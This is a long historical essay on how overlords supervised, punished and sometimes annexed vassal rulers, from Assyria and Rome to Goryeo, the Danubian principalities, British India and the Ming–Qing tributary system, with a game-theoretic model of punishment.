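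None of this helped a suzerain that would not or could not use force. In 1813 Napoleon was willing to use force but had lost his army. In 1935 the Allies had larger armies than Germany and knew more about it than Rome ever knew about Carthage, but they did not want another war. Athens kept most of its allies harmless for more than sixty years, but several revolted in 412 BC, the year after it lost a large fleet in Sicily.

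Rome was still strong and willing to act half a century after imposing its ban, so the ban was the most enforceable of the four and also the most dangerous to live under. The Senate could punish an invented breach as well as a real one, and no third power was in a position to object. A vassal that understood this had some reason to cheat early, while it still had weapons to bargain with, but Carthage handed over its catapults before it fought.

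## Supervising local rulers without replacing them

In the 670s BC Esarhaddon, the king of Assyria, left a local king named Baal in charge of the port of Tyre but put a royal deputy at his side. Oracc's *Esarhaddon's Treaty with Baal, King of Tyre*, a translation of the tablet, records that Baal could read Esarhaddon's letters only when this deputy was present. When the deputy was away, Baal had to wait for him to return. The deputy also seems to have joined the elders of Tyre when they met, though the tablet is broken at that point. In return, Tyre's merchants could trade along the coast from the Philistine towns to Byblos if they paid the usual tolls.

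Rome never had a resident deputy in Carthage, and relied on passing envoys and on a neighbour who wanted Carthage's land. A deputy was one of several ways a suzerain could control a ruler it did not want to replace. Investiture, such as the khans' yarlyk, gave the most control when several candidates wanted the same throne, because the suzerain could still replace the ruler with one of the losers. Hostages were a pledge of good behaviour and also potential replacements. In the 1440s the Ottoman sultan Murad II held two sons of the prince of Wallachia, and the Ottomans later backed each of them for their father's throne. One of them, Vlad the Impaler, later made war on the Ottomans, so an upbringing at the suzerain's court did not guarantee loyalty. Marriage tied the two ruling families together and could put the suzerain's own grandson on the vassal's throne. A suzerain could also depose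 a ruler, but then needed a successor whom the local people would obey.

In 672 BC Esarhaddon made people across his empire swear to support his son Assurbanipal as the next king and to report any "improper, unsuitable or unseemly word" about the kingship, as quoted in State Archives of Assyria online's *Neo-Assyrian Treaties and Loyalty Oaths*. According to Intertextual Bible's *Esarhaddon Succession Treaty*, officials cited their oaths to justify the denunciations they sent to the king. They either took the duty seriously or found it useful. In 670 BC Esarhaddon executed a large part of his own governing elite after a conspiracy, which Radner's *The Trials of Esarhaddon* reconstructs from the few surviving sources.

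Weaker rulers often asked for treaties with Assyria, according to Oracc's *The Succession Treaties of Esarhaddon*, because Assyrian backing protected them from rivals at home as well as from their neighbours. Esarhaddon's succession oath of 672 BC got Assurbanipal onto the throne peacefully three years later. The same settlement made his brother Šamaš-šumu-ukin heir to Babylon. The oath did not stop Šamaš-šumu-ukin from revolting in 652 BC, and Assurbanipal needed about four years to defeat him.

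Esarhaddon trusted his own governors no more than his vassals. The University of Toronto reports that a copy of the oath from Tayinat, in what is now southern Turkey, binds the governor of an Assyrian province and his officials. An emperor who replaced a local king with a governor therefore still had to supervise the governor.

### Punishing a vassal who may be innocent

Even with deputies and informers, a suzerain could not always tell whether a vassal had taken a bribe to let raiders cross the frontier from his territory or had done all he could to stop them. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), Padró i Miquel and Yared worked out the best policy for a suzerain in this position when neither side can commit to keeping its promises.

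In each period of their model, the suzerain first decides whether to intervene. If it doesn't, the vassal secretly chooses whether to make an effort to keep order, which lowers his payoff by η, and then a disturbance of varying size occurs. Large disturbances are more likely if he made no effort, but they can happen either way. If the suzerain intervenes, it keeps order with its own troops and chooses an intensity of force, i. At i = 0 it uses only the force needed to keep order. Force beyond that, such as burning villages, does nothing directly to prevent disturbances. It lowers the suzerain's payoff by Ai and does damage g(i) to the vassal, which rises with i at a decreasing rate.

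The suzerain does best when the vassal works to keep order, less well when it keeps order itself, and worst when it leaves a lazy vassal alone. The vassal would rather do the work than suffer any intervention. But if they dealt with each other only once, he would have no reason to do it. The suzerain would expect this and send its own troops, leaving both worse off than if the vassal could have made a binding promise to work.

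Because the relationship continues, the suzerain can do better. It leaves the vassal alone until a disturbance exceeds some threshold, s̃, and then punishes him for a while with more force than order requires. The vassal just finds it worth making the effort when

β[Φ(s̃, η) − Φ(s̃, 0)](U_c − U_p) = η

Φ is the probability that the disturbance stays below the threshold, so the term in square brackets is how much his effort improves his chance of avoiding punishment. U_c − U_p is what he loses when punishment replaces cooperation, and β is the weight both sides give to the next period compared with this one.

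Once this pattern is established, the vassal always tries to prevent disturbances between punishments, and the suzerain knows it, so each punishment falls on a vassal who was merely unlucky. If the suzerain excused him for that reason, the vassal could stop trying and blame every later disturbance on bad luck. Occasional punishment is therefore part of the best policy available, although it hurts both sides each time. A series of punitive expeditions doesn't prove that indirect control has failed, though a clumsy suzerain would also end up sending them.

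The punishments have to end because the suzerain could always stop using excess force and just keep order itself. It will pay for harsher measures only if it expects good service from the vassal afterwards. For the longest punishment it can credibly threaten, Padró i Miquel and Yared's equations reduce to

Ai = β(1 − d)(J_c − J_p)

where d is the chance that the punishment continues for another period and J_c − J_p is the value to the suzerain of having cooperation back.

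Suppose the suzerain loses 2 a year to disorder under a hard-working vassal and 6 when it keeps order itself. Let β be 0.9, and let the vassal have a one-in-nine chance each year of a disturbance bad enough to bring punishment. J_c − J_p is then 20, and the right-hand side is 18(1 − d). The suzerain can bear 18 of excess force per punishment on average, spread over many years or few. The third column of the table uses invented figures for the damage to the vassal beyond the burden of keeping order.

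| Cost of excess force per year | Average length of punishment | Vassal's loss per year | U_c − U_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 years | 5 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 3 years | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 2 years | 9 | 13.8 |

The middle option is the most frightening. When the suzerain intervenes, it also loses the 4 a year it saves through cooperation, so the three options cost it 7, 10 and 13 a year in total. Its best choice is the one that hurts the vassal most per unit of cost, which here is the middle option, with 8 of harm for a cost of 10. A more frightening punishment also lets the suzerain overlook more disturbances, so it needs to punish less often. The example leaves out this effect because it fixes the chance of punishment at one in nine.

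If keeping order becomes harder for the vassal, perhaps because his own people sympathise with the raiders, punishments become harsher, more frequent and shorter. They also become harsher if force becomes easier for the suzerain to use or if disturbances hurt it more, but then they become rarer and could become longer or shorter. A suzerain that could commit itself in advance would threaten to punish forever. Both sides would be better off at the outset under that threat, because the suzerain would rarely have to carry it out.

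Padró i Miquel and Yared also consider replacing the vassal. The suzerain should punish only by dismissal if the difficulty of replacing the vassal is below a certain level, and only by force if it is above that level. The sharp cutoff depends on their assumption that every candidate is equally good.

The paper illustrates the model with Rome's treatment of the German tribes. Julius Caesar crossed the Rhine in 55 and 53 BC to punish raids on Gaul and then withdrew. In AD 9 Arminius, a noble of the Cherusci whom Rome had made a citizen, destroyed three legions. A Roman army devastated the country between AD 14 and 16, until the emperor Tiberius called it back, remarking that he had achieved more there by policy than by force. Rome continued to hold the tribes responsible for raids from their land and sent further expeditions in AD 21, 42 and 50. It also made a nephew of Arminius king of the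 Cherusci.

The short, brutal campaigns and the return to the old terms fit the model well. Arminius himself fits badly, because nobody in Rome could have thought he had tried his best and been unlucky. The later raids fit better. A proper test would require knowing how many smaller raids Rome ignored, which Padró i Miquel and Yared do not try to count.

### Goryeo: the khan's sons-in-law

Goryeo, the kingdom that ruled Korea before Joseon, submitted to the Mongols in 1259 after nearly thirty years of invasions. Ten years later a Korean general deposed its king, Wonjong, but pressure from the Mongol ruler Khubilai returned him to the throne. Wonjong then asked Khubilai for a daughter to marry his heir, the future King Chungnyeol, and the wedding took place in 1274. From then on Goryeo's crown princes usually lived in the capital of the Yuan, Khubilai's dynasty in China, where they served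 in the imperial guard and married Mongol princesses before going home to rule.

The marriage gave Chungnyeol some protection from other forms of supervision. The Mongols had posted commissioners and troops in Korea, and in 1278 Chungnyeol visited his father-in-law and persuaded him to withdraw them. A king whose wife was a Mongol princess and whose son was growing up in the Yuan capital probably needed less supervision. He also outranked most of the officials the Yuan might have sent to supervise him.

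The Yuan court firmly controlled who became king of Korea, and supervised the installation of seven kings in a row. Twice a son replaced his father with Yuan approval, and within a few years the Yuan put the father back. The first of these sons was Chungseon, a grandson of Khubilai, who tried to reform the government in 1298 and lost his throne after several months. He spent the next ten years in the imperial guard, backed the winning side in a Yuan succession struggle in 1307, and got his throne back the following year. He then returned to the Yuan capital and tried to rule Korea from there. In 1343 Yuan envoys seized his grandson, King Chunghye, who had a reputation for violence. Chunghye died on the way to exile in southern China.

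A Goryeo king's most dangerous rivals were other Koreans with friends at the Yuan court. One branch of his family held a Yuan title in Liaodong, north-east of Beijing, where many Koreans lived, and pressed its own claim to the throne. In 1323 two Korean officials petitioned the Yuan to abolish the kingdom and make it an ordinary province. The Yuan refused. It could already threaten the king with other candidates for his throne, and a province would have needed salaried officials and a garrison.

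King Gongmin, who ended the arrangement, had spent ten years as a hostage in the Yuan capital and had married a Mongol princess. When he became king in 1351, the Gi were the most powerful family in Korea, and their daughter was a Yuan empress. In 1354 Goryeo sent soldiers to help the Yuan against rebels in China, and they came back knowing how badly the war was going. Two years later Gongmin invited several of the Gi to a banquet and had them killed with iron hammers. He hunted down their supporters, closed the Yuan's supervisory office and sent troops to retake territory in the north-east.

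The Yuan threatened to invade and then let the matter drop. It had controlled Goryeo's kings through hostages, marriages and rival claimants, but only as long as it could send an army to support its choice. Gongmin had spent ten years as a hostage at the Yuan court, so he was well placed to judge when the Yuan could no longer send one.

### Wallachia and Moldavia: appointed princes

Wallachia and Moldavia, two Christian principalities in what are now mainly Romania and Moldova, became Ottoman tributaries in the fifteenth century. The boyars, or nobles, chose a prince from the ruling family, and the sultan confirmed him. During the sixteenth century the Ottoman government in Constantinople took over the choice, and candidates borrowed heavily to outbid one another. A prince then had to pay again to stay in office. The Ottomans garrisoned fortresses on the edges of the two countries but let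 the prince and his boyars govern the rest.

In 1710 the sultan gave Moldavia to Dimitrie Cantemir, who had spent much of his life in Constantinople, first as a hostage for his father. Within months Cantemir signed a secret treaty with Peter the Great of Russia. The Ottomans defeated Peter on the river Pruth in 1711, and Cantemir fled to Russia. In 1714 the Ottomans deposed Constantin Brâncoveanu, the prince of Wallachia, who had also dealt with foreign powers, and beheaded him and his four sons.

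After this, the sultans stopped trusting local families and instead appointed Phanariots, who came from wealthy, mostly Greek-speaking families in the Phanar district of Constantinople. Many had served the Ottomans as interpreters and diplomats. They had relatives and property in the capital and little support in the countries they governed, so the sultan could usually dismiss one by sending a messenger. Constantine Mavrocordatos held Wallachia six times and Moldavia four times between 1730 and 1769.

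Replacing a prince had become easy enough to meet the cutoff in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, so dismissal took over from punitive campaigns. But frequent dismissal led to bad government. A prince who expected two or three years in office and owed money for his appointment had good reason to tax heavily and little reason to care what the country would yield later. His position was worse than that of the client in Kirk's model, who expects to still be there in the next period. So many peasants fled across the borders that Mavrocordatos abolished serfdom in the 1740s, partly to bring them back.

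The Ottomans knew how to set up a province, having done so in central Hungary in 1541. The Romanian historian P. P. Panaitescu argued that they did not annex the principalities because they could extract more from them indirectly. This is plausible, since besides tribute they took the payments for the throne and required grain and sheep for Constantinople at low prices. A second reason, by the late eighteenth century, was that Russia would probably have fought to prevent annexation.

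Russia also made it risky again for the sultan to replace a prince. After defeating the Ottomans in 1774, it gained the right to speak on behalf of the principalities, and in 1802 the sultan promised that princes would serve seven years unless Russia agreed to their removal. In 1806 the sultan dismissed both princes early because he suspected them of favouring Russia. He reinstated them under Russian pressure, but Russian troops marched in anyway and a six-year war followed.

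The Phanariot system ended in 1821, when Alexander Ypsilantis, the son of one of the dismissed princes, led a Greek uprising into Moldavia. The Ottomans crushed it. After three hundred years of increasing interference, they went back to choosing princes from local families because their own appointees had proved disloyal. Ottoman suzerainty lasted more than four centuries, until 1878, and neither country became a province.

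### British India: from advice to annexation and back

The East India Company, a trading company through which Britain conquered much of India, sold protection to Indian rulers. Under a subsidiary alliance, a ruler paid for Company troops stationed in or near his territory, gave up independent diplomacy and accepted a British Resident at his court. The governor-general, Richard Wellesley, made such an alliance with Hyderabad in 1798 and pressed neighbouring states to accept similar ones. A ruler who fell behind with payments could lose land. In 1801 Awadh, a rich state on the Ganges plain, gave up about half its territory.

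The East India Company needed very few officials to supervise Indian rulers. Fisher's *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (1984) compi's biographies of 615 men, virtually everyone who served in the Company's political branch between the 1760s and 1857. By comparison, Tipu Sultan would have needed at least 12,000 officials to fill the posts he planned for half of Mysore. In Fisher's account, a single Resident typically controlled a state through "advice" to its prince. The prince found this advice hard to refuse because the Company's troops kept him on his throne. Ministers learned to please the Resident, and people whom the ruler had turned down appealed to the Resident instead.

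The protection also weakened the rulers it was meant to support. Thomas Munro, a Company soldier and administrator, warned the governor-general in 1817 that Indians had usually got rid of a bad government by a palace coup, a rebellion or a foreign conquest. Company troops now prevented all three, so a ruler could neglect his country in safety. The Company then treated the neglect as a reason to interfere further. Munro's argument is the best reason to think that supervision leads to administration, because the supervisor helps cause the disorder he then has to correct.

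The process had gone as far as it could in Bengal, where the Company took over the government in the late eighteenth century and kept the nawab, its former ruler, as a pensioner at Murshidabad. Fisher cites Henry Torrens, a poetry-loving official disliked by his colleagues, who became the Resident there. The editor of Torrens's writings called it a post in which he had "little or nothing to do".

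Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states under the doctrine of lapse. A Hindu ruler without a son would normally adopt one, but Dalhousie held that an adopted son could not inherit a dependent state without British consent. He refused consent in states including Satara, Nagpur and Jhansi, and the Company took them over. Rulers often died without a direct heir, so continuing the policy would have led to many more annexations.

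Awadh's royal family had plenty of heirs, so Dalhousie used a different argument for annexing it. In the treaty of 1801, Awadh's ruler had promised to govern well and follow the Company's advice. William Sleeman, the Resident, toured the country in 1849–50 and described widespread violence and extortion, but he advised against annexation. Dalhousie's government decided that Awadh's rulers had broken the promise. King Wajid Ali Shah refused to sign his kingdom away, and in February 1856 the government annexed it anyway. The Company expected a surplus from Awadh's revenue.

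The next year much of the Bengal army mutinied. Many of its soldiers came from Awadh, which became one of the main centres of the revolt. Landlords who had lost estates under the new administration joined in. In Jhansi the widowed queen, Lakshmibai, eventually led troops against the British. Most of the surviving princes stayed loyal or neutral, and several sent soldiers to help the British. Lord Canning, Dalhousie's successor, compared their states to breakwaters in a storm.

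The British government took over from the Company in 1858, and Queen Victoria announced that it wanted no more Indian territory. Canning then gave the leading princes written guarantees that adopted sons could succeed them. In 1881 the British returned Mysore to its ruling family after fifty years of running it themselves. When they left India in 1947, more than 500 princely states covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent.

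After 1858 the British stopped annexing princely states, but princes had less freedom than before in running them. British officials decided disputed successions, chose tutors for young princes and had a say in their marriages. In 1875 they deposed the ruler of Baroda after accusing him of trying to poison the Resident. A commission of inquiry had split evenly, with its Indian members unconvinced of his guilt, so the government removed him for general misrule and installed a boy of twelve. In Kathiawar, in the west, ruling families divided their lands among so many sons that some states became too small to govern themselves, and British officials took over more than 2,000 square miles.

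### Does supervision become administration?

Assyrian history is good evidence for a drift towards direct rule. Tiglath-Pileser III, who became king in 745 BC, and his successors often annexed countries in stages. They first accepted tribute from a local king. If he revolted, they took some of his territory and installed a more obedient king, and if the new king revolted too, they made the country a province. The kingdom of Israel went through these stages in less than twenty years. It was paying tribute by 738 BC, lost Galilee and its king about six years later, and became a province around 720 BC after its last king, Hoshea, had withheld tribute and turned to Egypt.

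Esarhaddon's treatment of ports varied, however. He beheaded the king of Sidon in the 670s BC, made the city a province and gave two of its towns to Baal of Tyre. Baal soon sided with Egypt as well. He lost land on the coast but kept his throne and his island city. Tyre was hard to storm, and Assyria could benefit from its ships and trading contacts only while the Tyrians cooperated.

Roman emperors absorbed most of their client kingdoms over about a century and a half. Like Dalhousie, they often acted when a king died or when his subjects complained about him. Cappadocia became a province in AD 17, Thrace in 46 and the Nabataean kingdom, around Petra, in 106. Emperors sometimes reversed an annexation. Rome annexed Commagene, a small kingdom on the Euphrates, in AD 17, gave it back to the old dynasty in 38 and took it for good in 72. The Bosporan kingdom in Crimea stayed a client for more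 than three centuries.

One Roman annexation went much as Jhansi's did. Prasutagus, a client king in eastern Britain, tried to protect his family by leaving half his kingdom to the emperor Nero. When he died, around AD 60, Roman officials seized all of it. His widow, Boudica, led a revolt that destroyed three towns, including London. Rome put down the revolt but, unlike the British in India, did not restore client rule there. It had few other kings left in southern Britain to rely on, whereas Canning had hundreds of princes who had just proved useful.

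In most of these cases, the suzerain interfered more deeply over time, and Munro's argument helps explain why. A ruler who depends on outside troops loses the habit of governing and the respect of his subjects, and each crisis gives the suzerain another reason to step in. Goryeo is a partial exception because the Mongols withdrew their commissioners early, though they continued to depose kings.

Abolishing the local ruler was a separate step that did not automatically follow from controlling him. By the mid-eighteenth century the Ottomans controlled their princes almost completely and still kept them. Padró i Miquel and Yared concede that their model cannot explain why indirect control begins or ends, because its conditions never change. The bargaining model's cost threshold is more useful for explaining these changes. In Awadh, Dalhousie expected direct rule to pay for itself, but he badly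 underestimated the cost of putting down a revolt. After 1857 the British had a better idea of that cost and stopped annexing.

A client king could also make his country easier to govern for whoever came next. Herod of Judea built a harbour city at Caesarea, which Roman governors later used as their capital. He also ruled without Roman troops stationed in Judea, according to Padró i Miquel and Yared, which the governors could not easily do. Rome deposed his son in AD 6 and made Judea a province. It remained one except for a few years under Herod's grandson, and holding it eventually took up to three legions.

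## China, its tributaries and the steppe

Unlike Baal of Tyre and the princes of India, most kings who paid tribute to the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) or the Qing (1644–1911) had no supervisor at court. They dealt with their suzerain mainly by sending envoys. A Vietnamese mission could include hundreds of people, among them scholar-officials, interpreters and physicians. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes a journey of several months, followed by about six months in Beijing.

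Chinese officials met the mission at a fixed point on the border, checked its papers and paid for its food and transport from there. In the capital the envoys rehearsed the ceremony, presented their ruler's letter and gifts, and performed the kowtow, the same kneeling and bowing that King Injo of Korea had done for the Qing emperor. The letter was dated by the emperor's calendar, which the court sent to its vassals. A king who counted the years by the emperor's reign acknowledged him as his superior. The emperor gave the envoys a banquet and return gifts, and merchants travelling with the mission could then sell their goods, usually for a few days at the envoys' hostel.

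When a vassal king died, his heir reported the death and asked for investiture, which an imperial envoy brought to him. The American historian John Fairbank compared this to the Pope or the great powers recognizing a European ruler (cited in Andornino 2006, *The Nature and Linkages of China's Tributary System*).

### Why the emperor overpaid

According to Shu's *Hegemon and Instability*, the emperor's gifts usually matched the tribute in value and often exceeded it. Tributaries profited more from trade. Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, notes that the Ming allowed foreign trade only through tribute missions, so permission to send one was in effect a trading licence. Ashikaga Yoshimitsu, a Japanese shogun who wanted the income, signed himself "subject, the king of Japan" in 1401, and generations of the Japanese elite denounced him for it.

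Japanese missions sold swords to the Ming government. In 1432 they brought about 3,000 and received 10,000 copper coins for each. In 1453 they brought nearly 10,000, and Chinese officials halved the price. The court also restricted how often each country could send a mission and how many people could come, which limited the cost of its generosity.

In return, as Andornino describes it, tribute supported the emperor's claim to rule "All Under Heaven", brought in military supplies such as horses, and gave the court a way to buy off dangerous neighbours. Foreign envoys bowing in the palace were especially useful to an emperor with a weak claim to the throne. The Yongle emperor, who had taken the throne from his nephew in 1402, sent fleets as far as East Africa that brought back envoys.

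A vassal gained recognition that he could use against rivals at home and against other overlords. In 1370 a Ming envoy promised Brunei the same treatment as Java, which was then Brunei's overlord. Protection was much less reliable. When the Portuguese seized Malacca in 1511, its sultan appealed to the Ming as a loyal tributary. The Ming eventually imprisoned a Portuguese embassy but sent no fleet.

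Not every vassal profited from the tribute system. In the early fifteenth century, Korea, which had few mines, owed the Ming 150 taels of gold and 700 taels of silver a year (a tael was a little under 40 grams). It also had to send horses, eunuchs and young women for the palace. In 1429, the Ming agreed to take horses and cloth instead of the gold and silver.

### Was there a system?

Fairbank began describing these practices as a single system in the 1940s. He sorted China's neighbours into three zones. The first contained Korea, Vietnam, the Ryukyu Islands and sometimes Japan, which were closest to China in both distance and culture. The second contained the nomads and semi-nomads of Inner Asia, and the third contained everyone farther away. He knew that his evidence was one-sided. Chinese records listed Lord Macartney as a tributary envoy, although Britain had sent him in 1793 to negotiate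 about trade, and Fairbank asked what this implied about the missions of earlier centuries. He concluded that the "Chinese world order" was a unified idea only in China, and even there only as an ideal.

Later writers often dropped this caution. Perdue (2015), in *The Tenacious Tributary System*, objects that no Chinese dynasty ever used the term "tributary system", and thinks it became popular because it offers a neat contrast between China and the West. Zhang (2009), in *Chinese primacy in East Asian history*, compared the early Ming's relations with Korea, Japan and the Mongols and found that they varied too much to be described as one system. The Ming tried to dominate all three, and each accommodated or resisted as its interests and strength allowed. Lee, in *China's Hegemony*, attributes much of this variation to domestic politics, because a king with an insecure throne had more use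 for a Chinese patent of investiture.

David Kang, a political scientist, makes the strongest claim for the system, arguing that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan rarely fought one another because they shared a Confucian culture and accepted a ranking with China at the top. He has challenged sceptics to show that the neighbours were flattering China while privately resenting it.

Hui (2023), in *'Getting Asia right'*, collects some evidence that tributary rulers did not always accept the subordinate status they acknowledged to China. King Gongmin of Korea, who had just thrown off Mongol control, agreed to become a Ming tributary in 1370. He avoided the envoy who brought a stone marking Korea's subordinate status, and later threw the stone away. A generation later, King Taejong told his officials to serve the Ming with complete integrity while strengthening fortifications and storing supplies.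 He complained of having to restrain his anger. Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings when writing to China but emperors at home, a title the Chinese reserved for their own ruler.

Taejong's private anger counts against the claim that vassals obeyed because they thought the ranking was right, but it does not fully refute Kang's argument. Taejong and the Ming both knew which letters, gifts and gestures would count as submission, so he could satisfy a stronger neighbour without giving up his kingdom. Common rules can help keep the peace even if one side resents following them.

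### Counting the wars

Kang's 2010 book, *East Asia Before the West*, lists six major wars between 1368 and 1841, only two of which count as wars between Confucian states.

| War | How Kang treated it |
|---|---|
| Ming invasion of Vietnam, 1407–28 | Counted |
| Japanese invasion of Korea, 1592–98 | Counted |
| Manchu conquest of China, 1618–44 | Left out, because the Manchus were nomads |
| Manchu invasions of Korea, 1627 and 1637 | Left out for the same reason |
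| Qing conquest of Xinjiang, 1690 and 1757 | Left out, because the Zunghar Mongols were nomads |
| Opium War with Britain, 1839–41 | Left out, because Britain was not Confucian |
| Qing intervention in Vietnam, 1788–89 | Not on the list |

Hui points out that this list classes the Manchus as nomads when they attack Korea but as "Chinese" when they conquer Xinjiang. The Manchus were in fact farmers and hunters with a working bureaucracy before they took Beijing. Adding their two invasions of Korea and the Vietnamese war of 1788 brings the total to five wars in 474 years. That is still few, so the peace was real, but an argument about its cause depends a good deal on which wars are counted. The original count leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea, which are the clearest case of a suzerain making a vassal by force.

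Kang and colleagues coded every violent incident between 1365 and 1789 in a Vietnamese court history that the Nguyen dynasty published in 1884, recording who took part and the type of conflict. They classified attempts at conquest and major mobilisations as interstate wars, and local fighting with no such aim as border skirmishes. Studies of modern wars usually require 1,000 battle deaths, but the court history has no casualty figures, so the coders had to judge each case from the text.

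The study found 279 incidents, of which 100 were internal revolts, 89 were struggles over who should rule, 69 belonged to interstate wars and 18 were border skirmishes. It gives two figures for the number of years with an interstate war, 39 and 27, which are 9 and 6 per cent of the period. It found little sign that Vietnam's rulers fortified the northern border or looked for allies against China. Most military preparations were for trouble at home.

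These figures are good evidence that Vietnamese kings had more to fear from their own subjects than from China in an ordinary year. They are weaker evidence that China was unimportant, because the Chinese state appears 47 times as a participant, more than Champa (30) and Laos (6) combined. Most of those 47 entries, however, come from the Ming occupation. Kang and colleagues also concede that their data can't show that hierarchy caused peace. Vietnam was China's vassal for nearly the whole period, so there is no similar stretch without hierarchy to compare.

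For *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (2025), Gigante, Stone and colleagues built a newer dataset covering China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam from 1598 to 1894. They describe relations as often tenuous and based more on shared interests than on communal feeling. Their period starts just after the two wars that Kang counted.

Chinese suzerainty did not stop vassals from fighting each other. Shu lists centuries of war between Vietnam and its southern neighbour Champa, and between Siam and Burma. Most of these states were Chinese tributaries at least some of the time. In 1471 Vietnam captured Champa's capital and annexed much of the country. The Ming told Vietnam to return the land, but Vietnam kept it and continued to send tribute.

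### Vietnam under Ming rule, 1407–1427

The first Ming emperor, Hongwu, left his descendants a list of fifteen countries they should not invade, including Vietnam. His son Yongle invaded Vietnam within a decade of Hongwu's death.

In 1400 a minister, Ho Quy Ly, deposed Vietnam's Tran dynasty, which the Ming recognised. A man claiming to be a Tran prince asked China for help, and the Yongle emperor sent an escort to put him on the throne. Ho's troops ambushed the party just over the border. Yongle, furious at the deception, asked what his armies were for if he did not punish it. He sent a force that Kang and colleagues put at 215,000 men, and in 1407 he made Vietnam a province.

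News of the invasion alarmed Korea, where Taejong formally adopted a policy of "serving the great" to avoid similar treatment. Whatever the Ming gained by frightening Korea, they also faced twenty years of revolt in Vietnam. Ming officials took over the mines and the salt trade and opened Chinese schools. A landowner named Le Loi rebelled in 1418. He lost badly in 1422 and asked for peace, then began again after Yongle's death. By 1427 he held almost everything outside Hanoi. When he destroyed a relief army near the Chi Lang pass, the Ming gave up and withdrew 86,000 people.

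Kang and colleagues present the withdrawal largely as a choice, since the court had come to see Vietnam as a distraction. Hui emphasises defeat. The Xuande emperor had told his advisers in 1426, before the worst losses, that he would like to make Vietnam a tributary again, and supporters of withdrawal pointed out that it had been a burden to the Han dynasty too. The Ming could have raised another army, but Le Loi's guerrillas had pushed the cost of direct rule far above anything the Ming could collect from the province. Butcher and Griffiths's bargaining model centres on this comparison between what a province is worth and the cost of holding it.

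Le Loi sent tribute almost as soon as he had won, including gold figures to make amends for the Chinese generals who had died. The Xuande emperor insisted on a Tran king for several years, but in 1431 he authorised Le Loi to take "temporary" charge of the country. Vietnam gave up little under this arrangement, and the emperor could treat a lost war as the appointment of a vassal.

The Ming lost Vietnam near the height of their power, whereas earlier dynasties had lost it when they were weak and their successors had tried to retake it. Hui, following the political scientist Brantly Womack, considers the Ming loss the point when China stopped thinking of Vietnam as a missing province. If that is right, the long peace that Kang and colleagues measured began with Vietnam's defeat of the Ming.

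China again used force or threats against Vietnam. In 1540 the Ming assembled about 100,000 men on the border to settle a dispute between two Vietnamese dynasties. Mac Dang Dung, the ruler of one of them, crossed the border bareheaded on his hands and knees with forty officials, and the Ming army withdrew. In 1788 the Qing sent troops to restore a king whom rebels had driven out. Chinese records put the force at about 8,000 and Vietnamese records at 200,000, but both record its defeat. The winner, Nguyen Hue, immediately apologised and sent tribute, and the Qing invested him as king in place of the man they had tried to restore.

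### The defence of Korea, 1592–1598

In 1592 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had recently unified Japan, sent an army of more than 150,000 men to invade Korea, intending to go on and conquer China. The army took Seoul in about three weeks. King Seonjo fled to the Yalu River, Korea's border with China, and asked the Ming for help.

The Ming first sent about 3,000 men, whom the Japanese destroyed at Pyongyang. A second army of around 40,000 retook the city in early 1593. Three years of negotiations followed, with the Koreans mostly excluded. Hideyoshi demanded half of Korea and a Ming princess for the Japanese emperor, while the Ming offered to invest him as king of Japan. Go-betweens on both sides concealed how far apart the terms were, and when Hideyoshi found out in 1596, he ordered a second invasion. It ended when he died in 1598.

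Malacca had also been a loyal tributary, but it did not lie on an invasion route to Beijing. Hui argues that the Ming fought in Korea reluctantly and in its own defence, at a cost of more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years of the government's income. Kang gives more weight to the withdrawal of Ming troops, who could move freely through the devastated kingdom but left by 1600. He thinks the Ming could have taken Korea if it had wanted to, while Hui replies that it was exhausted.

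Both may be right, and annexation would have made little sense in any case, because the Ming already had a friendly buffer state whose government could raise its own soldiers. Some officials in Beijing suggested dividing Korea or putting it under Chinese control because Seonjo had defended it so badly, but the court did neither.

The war's effect on Korean politics is the best evidence for Kang's view that Chinese authority rested on more than force. Many Korean officials believed that the Ming had saved their country. In 1619 King Gwanghaegun reluctantly sent about 13,000 men to help the Ming against the Manchus, then tried to stay on good terms with both. This was prudent, because the Ming was losing. In 1623 Korean nobles deposed him, partly for betraying the Ming, and put Injo on the throne, even though the Ming could no longer punish Korea for disloyalty. The nobles' loyalty to the Ming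 helped to bring on the Manchu invasions.

### Qing Korea after 1637

The terms that Injo accepted in 1637 came partly from Mongol practice and owed little to Confucian tradition. Hui, drawing on the historian Timothy Brook, traces the hostages and the ban on fortifications, among other terms, to the Mongols. The yearly tribute also followed a Mongol model, in which payments were state revenue and were meant to be burdensome. The first list included 100 taels of gold, 1,000 taels of silver, 10,000 bags of rice and more than 10,000 bolts of cloth, as well as furs, paper, knives and horn for making bows.

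The Qing soon needed Korea's tribute less. In 1640 it cut the rice to 1,000 bags, and after it had taken China, which had far larger revenue, it reduced the tribute several more times. By the early eighteenth century it had stopped requiring gold and silver. Korea's missions then looked much like other tribute missions, although the Korean historian Chun Hae-jong compared the gifts in both directions and concluded that Korea still lost money on them.

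Koreans complied without accepting that the Qing deserved to rule. One of the two princes whom Injo sent as hostages became King Hyojong in 1649, after eight years in Manchu hands. He built up his army and planned to attack the Qing to avenge the Ming. He never attacked, and in 1654 and 1658 he sent musketeers to help the Qing fight Russians on the Amur River. In 1704 King Sukjong built an altar in the palace grounds to honour the Ming emperor who had saved Korea from Hideyoshi. Scholars kept dating private writings by the reign of the last Ming emperor, while official letters to Beijing used the Qing calendar.

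Japan and Vietnam also regarded the Manchus as barbarians. Yet Korea and the Qing did not fight again after 1637, which suggests that peace did not depend on admiration for China's rulers. Korea's obedience is easier to explain by the two invasions it had just lost and by terms that became lighter over time. Familiar ceremonies may also have helped Korean officials serve a government they despised.

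### Payments to the Xiongnu

Korea and Vietnam benefited because Chinese emperors usually had more dangerous enemies to the north. The Tang dynasty, for example, gave up its conquests in Korea in the 670s partly because Tibetans and Turks were attacking it elsewhere. On the northern frontier, emperors often paid their neighbors.

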